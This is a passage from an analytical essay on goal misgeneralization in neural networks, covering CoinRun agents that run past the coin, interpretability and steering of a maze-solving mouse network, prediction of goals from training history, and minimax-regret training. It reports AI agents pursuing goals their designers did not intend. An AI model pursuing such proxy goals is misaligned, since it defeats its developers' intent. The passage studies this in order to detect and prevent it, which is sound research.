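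The mix of inputs matters just as much. A purpose-based description normally predicts success, so it is bound to do badly on inputs chosen because the network fails on them. Huang and colleagues balanced their tests so that half of the answers were wrong, which is reasonable for comparing methods of detecting errors. Always predicting success would be right 50% of the time on such a set. Llama answered 83% of the prompts with Chinese names correctly, so on the natural mix the same strategy would be right 83% of the time, without any knowledge of the model's internals. A procedure-based description has to improve on that figure. It should also get credit for predicting the particular wrong answer, which a purpose-based description cannot do.

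Finally, researchers should compare how well both kinds of description predict behaviour with how well simple measurements such as entropy and training settings do. If the simple measurements predict it just as well, the descriptions may still explain the behaviour, but they are not needed to predict it.

A contest announced in July 2026 has some of these features. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive a hard mathematics problem and a model that solves it. They must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem is altered, for instance by changing the side lengths of a triangle. Mathematicians have written the solutions as short programs, so the organisers can generate many altered versions with known answers. The organisers keep thirty problems hidden on their servers and leave out cases where the model does not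 consistently succeed or fail.

In early trials on one model, a probe of its internal state was up to 58% accurate and a classifier based on its uncertainty up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error overlap, so the order could change. The contest ranks entries by accuracy alone and does not require entrants to describe either purpose or steps. An entrant could therefore win with a better measure of uncertainty without showing how the model solves the problems.

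## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

The networks discussed so far mostly give one answer to one input. A game-playing agent makes many moves in a row, so it can fail while appearing skillful. It may avoid every obstacle and take a sensible route to a place its designers did not want it to go. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent as a whole has failed by its designers' standard, although nothing inside it seems to have stopped working.

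### Skilled and unskilled failures

These agents learn by reinforcement learning. The network receives a picture of the game, chooses a move and sometimes earns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the weights to make moves that led to more reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing moves is the agent's policy.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal misgeneralization formally. Let *U* be the score that training rewards. An agent misgeneralizes its goal in new situations if it meets two conditions:

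1. In every kind of situation used in training, its policy earns as much *U* on average as any policy could.
2. In the new situations, its policy is the best possible for some other score *U*′, but it earns far less *U* than the best policy would.

In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does badly at everything. It might run into walls or stand still.

As worded, the second condition is too easy to meet. If *U*′ is 1 whatever happens, every policy is optimal for *U*′, including standing still, so a capability failure would count as goal misgeneralization. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar problem for an earlier measure of goal-directedness. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random gets as much cheese as any other, so we cannot tell from its route whether it is looking for cheese. The definition therefore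 needs some limit on which scores count as goals.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by comparing two explanations of an agent's route. One is that the agent is heading for a target, and the other is that it follows a fixed table that assigns a move to whatever is directly in front of it. They call the behavior goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its route is more probable under the first explanation. They tested the method on routes they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the target's former location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for routes that wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

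An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any of the equally successful agents may produce one with the wrong goal. In one of their examples, a program learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the program may learn to predict what the human engineer who supplied the labels would say. It would then repeat the engineer's mistakes on code with subtle faults.

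### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

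An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how many times the agent would have hit it. Agents that could see the coin missed it less often than agents that couldn't, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin therefore seems to have influenced their moves somewhat, though not enough to stop most of them from running past it.

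When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the new levels. Placing it randomly in more of the training levels reduced misses further.

### What each description predicts

Suppose the coin is halfway along the level. Three descriptions that fit the agent's behaviour in training lead to different predictions.

| Description | Prediction |
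|---|---|
| Collects the coin (the designers' purpose) | goes to the coin |
| Does what earned reward in training (the selection history) | goes to the coin or to the right-hand end |
| Moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way (an invented procedure) | runs past the coin unless it is in the way |

Predictions based on the designers' purpose are clear but usually wrong. The selection history doesn't clearly predict what the agent will do, because every rewarded run in training reached both the coin and the right-hand end. One could argue that only the coin produced the reward, but we would still have to choose between the coin and the right-hand end, just as we have to choose between flies and small dark things for the frog that catches flies by snapping at small dark things.

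The procedure gives the right prediction, but Langosco and colleagues did not look for the steps their agent carries out. After seeing the agent run past the coin, they inferred from its behaviour that its goal was to move right, which is also a description by purpose.

The researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end rather than just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped or turned back.

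The same experiment provides unusually direct evidence that selection history does not determine which goal a network learns. The network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and in levels with a permeable wall it was highest just before the agent reached the wall. Although the actor and the critic share most of the network and learned from the same levels and rewards, neither learned to favour the coin, and the actor tends to move right while the critic gives its highest estimates near the wall.

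Langosco and colleagues found other cases in which training was consistent with two goals. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

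### Inside an agent that looks for cheese

We need to look inside an agent to find out whether a description of steps does better. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, with 3.5 million weights, that was trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five square region in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

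The network processes the picture of the maze in channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly preserve the picture's layout. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which high values marked the cheese's position.

If the channels affect the mouse's route only by marking the cheese, replacing their values with values from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved to its location in the other maze. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes at the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The network's preferred move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was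 in the same place and in 40% when it was not.

The difference supports their account, but the 11% shows that the channels also carry other information that affects the route. The 40% is harder to interpret because even a perfect account would not predict 100%. Two positions of the cheese may require the same move, and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese.

A broader test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the network's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

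| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing the values in the cheese channels with values from a maze that had its cheese in the same place still had about 70% as much effect as using values from a random maze. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They point out that the same average could come from many trivial changes or from a few changes at important squares.

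### Redirecting the mouse

In one intervention, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation in one cheese channel, setting it to a high value at the position that corresponds to a chosen square of the maze. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The intervention did not work for every square, and it worked less well for squares further from the mouse's usual path to the top right.

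The researchers measured success by the average probability of each correct step on the direct route to the chosen square, using mazes without cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.695, the mouse has only a 2.6% chance of making all ten without a detour. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either intervention, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that they did not identify.

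In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference while the mouse was moving made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make it more likely. They suggest that subtracting the difference usually hides the cheese from the network. If the difference instead encoded how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese, one would expect adding it to have some effect. The subtraction also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

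They made a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which an open path led further into the corner. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

### How well the findings predicted the mouse's choices

Mini and colleagues also tried to predict where the mouse would go when they did not interfere with it. They used about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting the cheese, as the designers' purpose would suggest, would have been right in 71.4% of them. The designers' purpose is therefore a better guide to this agent than to the one in CoinRun.

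Their own prediction used three distances:

- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

They fitted a formula to the mouse's choices in 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. It predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting the cheese. The mouse was less likely to choose the cheese as any of the three distances increased.

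The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choices even after the researchers had taken the number of steps into account. A mouse that wanted the most reward in the least time would care about the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The researchers suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it, although they are less sure of this than of the effect of the number of steps. Nobody would have expected the effect of straight-line distance from the descriptions "goes to the cheese" or "goes to the corner".

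However, the formula does not use the 11 channels or any other finding about the inside of the network. Anyone who had watched the mouse in a few thousand mazes could have produced it. The channels helped the researchers predict the effects of their own interventions, but the researchers did not use them to predict what the mouse would do in an unaltered maze. A procedure-based description could predict that only if it included how later layers weigh the position of the cheese against the attraction of the corner, and nobody has worked out those steps.

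### Predicting from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training, without examining its internals. They trained 298 agents to move through small mazes and reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. In some stages the maze also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

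They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects 100 times. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though their training had not taught them to choose between most of these objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

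Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. To predict them, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. Each number corresponds to a colour or a shape, and together they determine how much the agent values any object. If two objects have values *v_A* and *v_B*, the agent chooses A over B with probability

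1/(1 + e^−(*v_A* − *v_B*)).

As a hypothetical example of how the simulation works, suppose an agent learns to find a red cross, then a red plus sign. Training raises the value of its goal to 5, with four fifths of any increase going to the shape and one fifth to the colour.

| | Red | Cross | Plus | Red cross | Red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| After the second stage | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

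The red plus starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red, so training adds only 4. Although the agent's latest training rewarded only the red plus, it now values the red cross more and would choose the cross 69% of the time. Reversing the order of the stages would reverse this preference. Brown and Young observed both effects in the example, that a repeated feature gains value and that it leaves less for the new feature to gain.

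Their full method has 57 adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the network learns to value each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. They fit these numbers to the behaviour of trained agents. Even when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains little of the variation.

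The selection history of an agent trained on red crosses does not determine whether it will go for a red plus or a black cross. But we can often predict its choice if we also know how quickly networks of this kind learn about shapes and colours. The training settings of the bracket networks also helped predict their behaviour when similar networks were available for comparison.

Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for goals that are harder to divide into parts.

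### Training on the levels that matter

Developers can also try to make the training history less ambiguous. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training in which a few levels separate the intended goal from another one. Suppose the best possible score is 1 in every level and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of them. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with this agent.

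Their alternative relies on regret, the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 in any level where the cheese is not in the corner. In minimax-regret training, an automated opponent searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable, its score will be close to the best possible in any mixture of the available levels. The corner-seeking agent's worst-case regret of 1 is too high to meet this condition.

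Real training methods only approximate this ideal. In two of the three games tested, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method succeeded in all three games even when only 0.001% of the initial levels separated the goals, but it was given the exact best score for each level, which developers usually don't know. When the same method had to estimate that score in a game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

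Ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner when 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In those levels, agents were rewarded only for reaching the cheese, so the selection history favoured that goal. This complicates the idea that goal misgeneralization occurs because selection history favours neither goal. A selected-effects theorist could say that there was selection for reaching the cheese, but that it was too weak to shape the agents' behaviour.

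The method also works only if the developers can generate levels that separate the goals, and if their reward is correct in those levels, including ones they never thought about.

### Whether the goal is inside the agent

Mini and colleagues describe their 11 channels as representations of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object to the general idea that an agent's goal must be encoded inside it. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think cheese could still be its goal, because a goal depends partly on the agent's surroundings.

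Langosco and colleagues' agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line is close to a real example. In training, the line was the only yellow object to find, so one could say the agent was looking for the line. Examining its activations might show that it responds to yellow, but not whether choosing the gem was therefore a mistake. A similar question applies to the 11 channels, since they could mark where the cheese is without marking it as something to pursue.

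The CoinRun agent may not represent a goal at all. To run to the end of a level, it needs only a tendency to move right and the ability to get past obstacles. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, and argue that the mice did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it.

They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many different forms for such a classifier to recognise. But this is weak evidence against studying one network in detail, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Mini and colleagues changed activations in a single network and observed where the mouse went, rather than trying to read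 a goal from raw weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measurements of goal-directedness show how well a particular model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They accept that such measurements can still be useful. For example, we can predict that changing the activation will often send the mouse to another square, even if we haven't decided whether the channel represents a goal.

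### Can the whole fail when every part works?

For example, an imaginary agent has two parts that score its possible moves. One adds 3 points to any move towards the top-right corner, and the other adds 10/*d* points to any move towards the cheese, where *d* is the distance to the cheese. The agent makes the move with the most points. In training, the cheese was always in that corner, so both parts favoured the same moves.

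Suppose the cheese is in the opposite direction from the corner. At a distance of 2, the cheese adds 5 points, so the agent goes towards it. At a distance of 5, the cheese adds only 2 points, so the agent goes to the corner. Both parts still calculate what they calculated in training, and the second part has located the cheese correctly. Mini and colleagues' mouse also chose distant cheese less often, although nobody has shown that its network works this way.

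Whatever sets the balance between 3 and 10/*d* has arguably not failed either. This balance made no difference to any move in training, so training cannot have selected it for choosing the cheese over the corner. The real mouse is a less extreme case, because its cheese could be anywhere in a region of 25 squares, so following the cheese mattered for the last few steps. Two similar networks, trained with the cheese confined to a single square or to a two-by-two region, did not pursue cheese outside the larger corner region at all. Training may therefore have given the cheese channels a function near the corner that does not clearly extend to the rest of the maze.

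As with the digit-comparing network, the designers' purpose does not determine which part fell short. When the cheese is at a distance of 5, removing the corner part would correct the agent's choice, but so would changing 10/*d* to 20/*d*, which gives the cheese 4 points.

Whether every part of the agent has performed its function depends on what those functions are, as with the frog's detector. The part that moves the agent towards the corner misfires when the cheese is elsewhere if its function is to lead the agent to cheese, but succeeds if its function is only to move the agent towards the corner. The agent can therefore fail without damage to any part, but perhaps not without a misfire.

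Improving one part of an agent can make the failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead, using one part to predict the results of its moves and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions would normally prevent capability failures, but if the judgements favour the wrong goal, they help the agent reach it. In CoinRun, an agent that was worse at jumping would have reached the wrong end of the level less often.

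The CoinRun agent fits neither of Floridi and colleagues' kinds of malfunction. It is no less reliable than others of its type, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starting weights. It also does not perform its task with an unwanted side effect, because it usually fails the task in the new levels. Floridi and colleagues would probably blame the people who chose the training levels. That diagnosis is useful here, because moving the coin in 2% of those levels largely prevented the failure.
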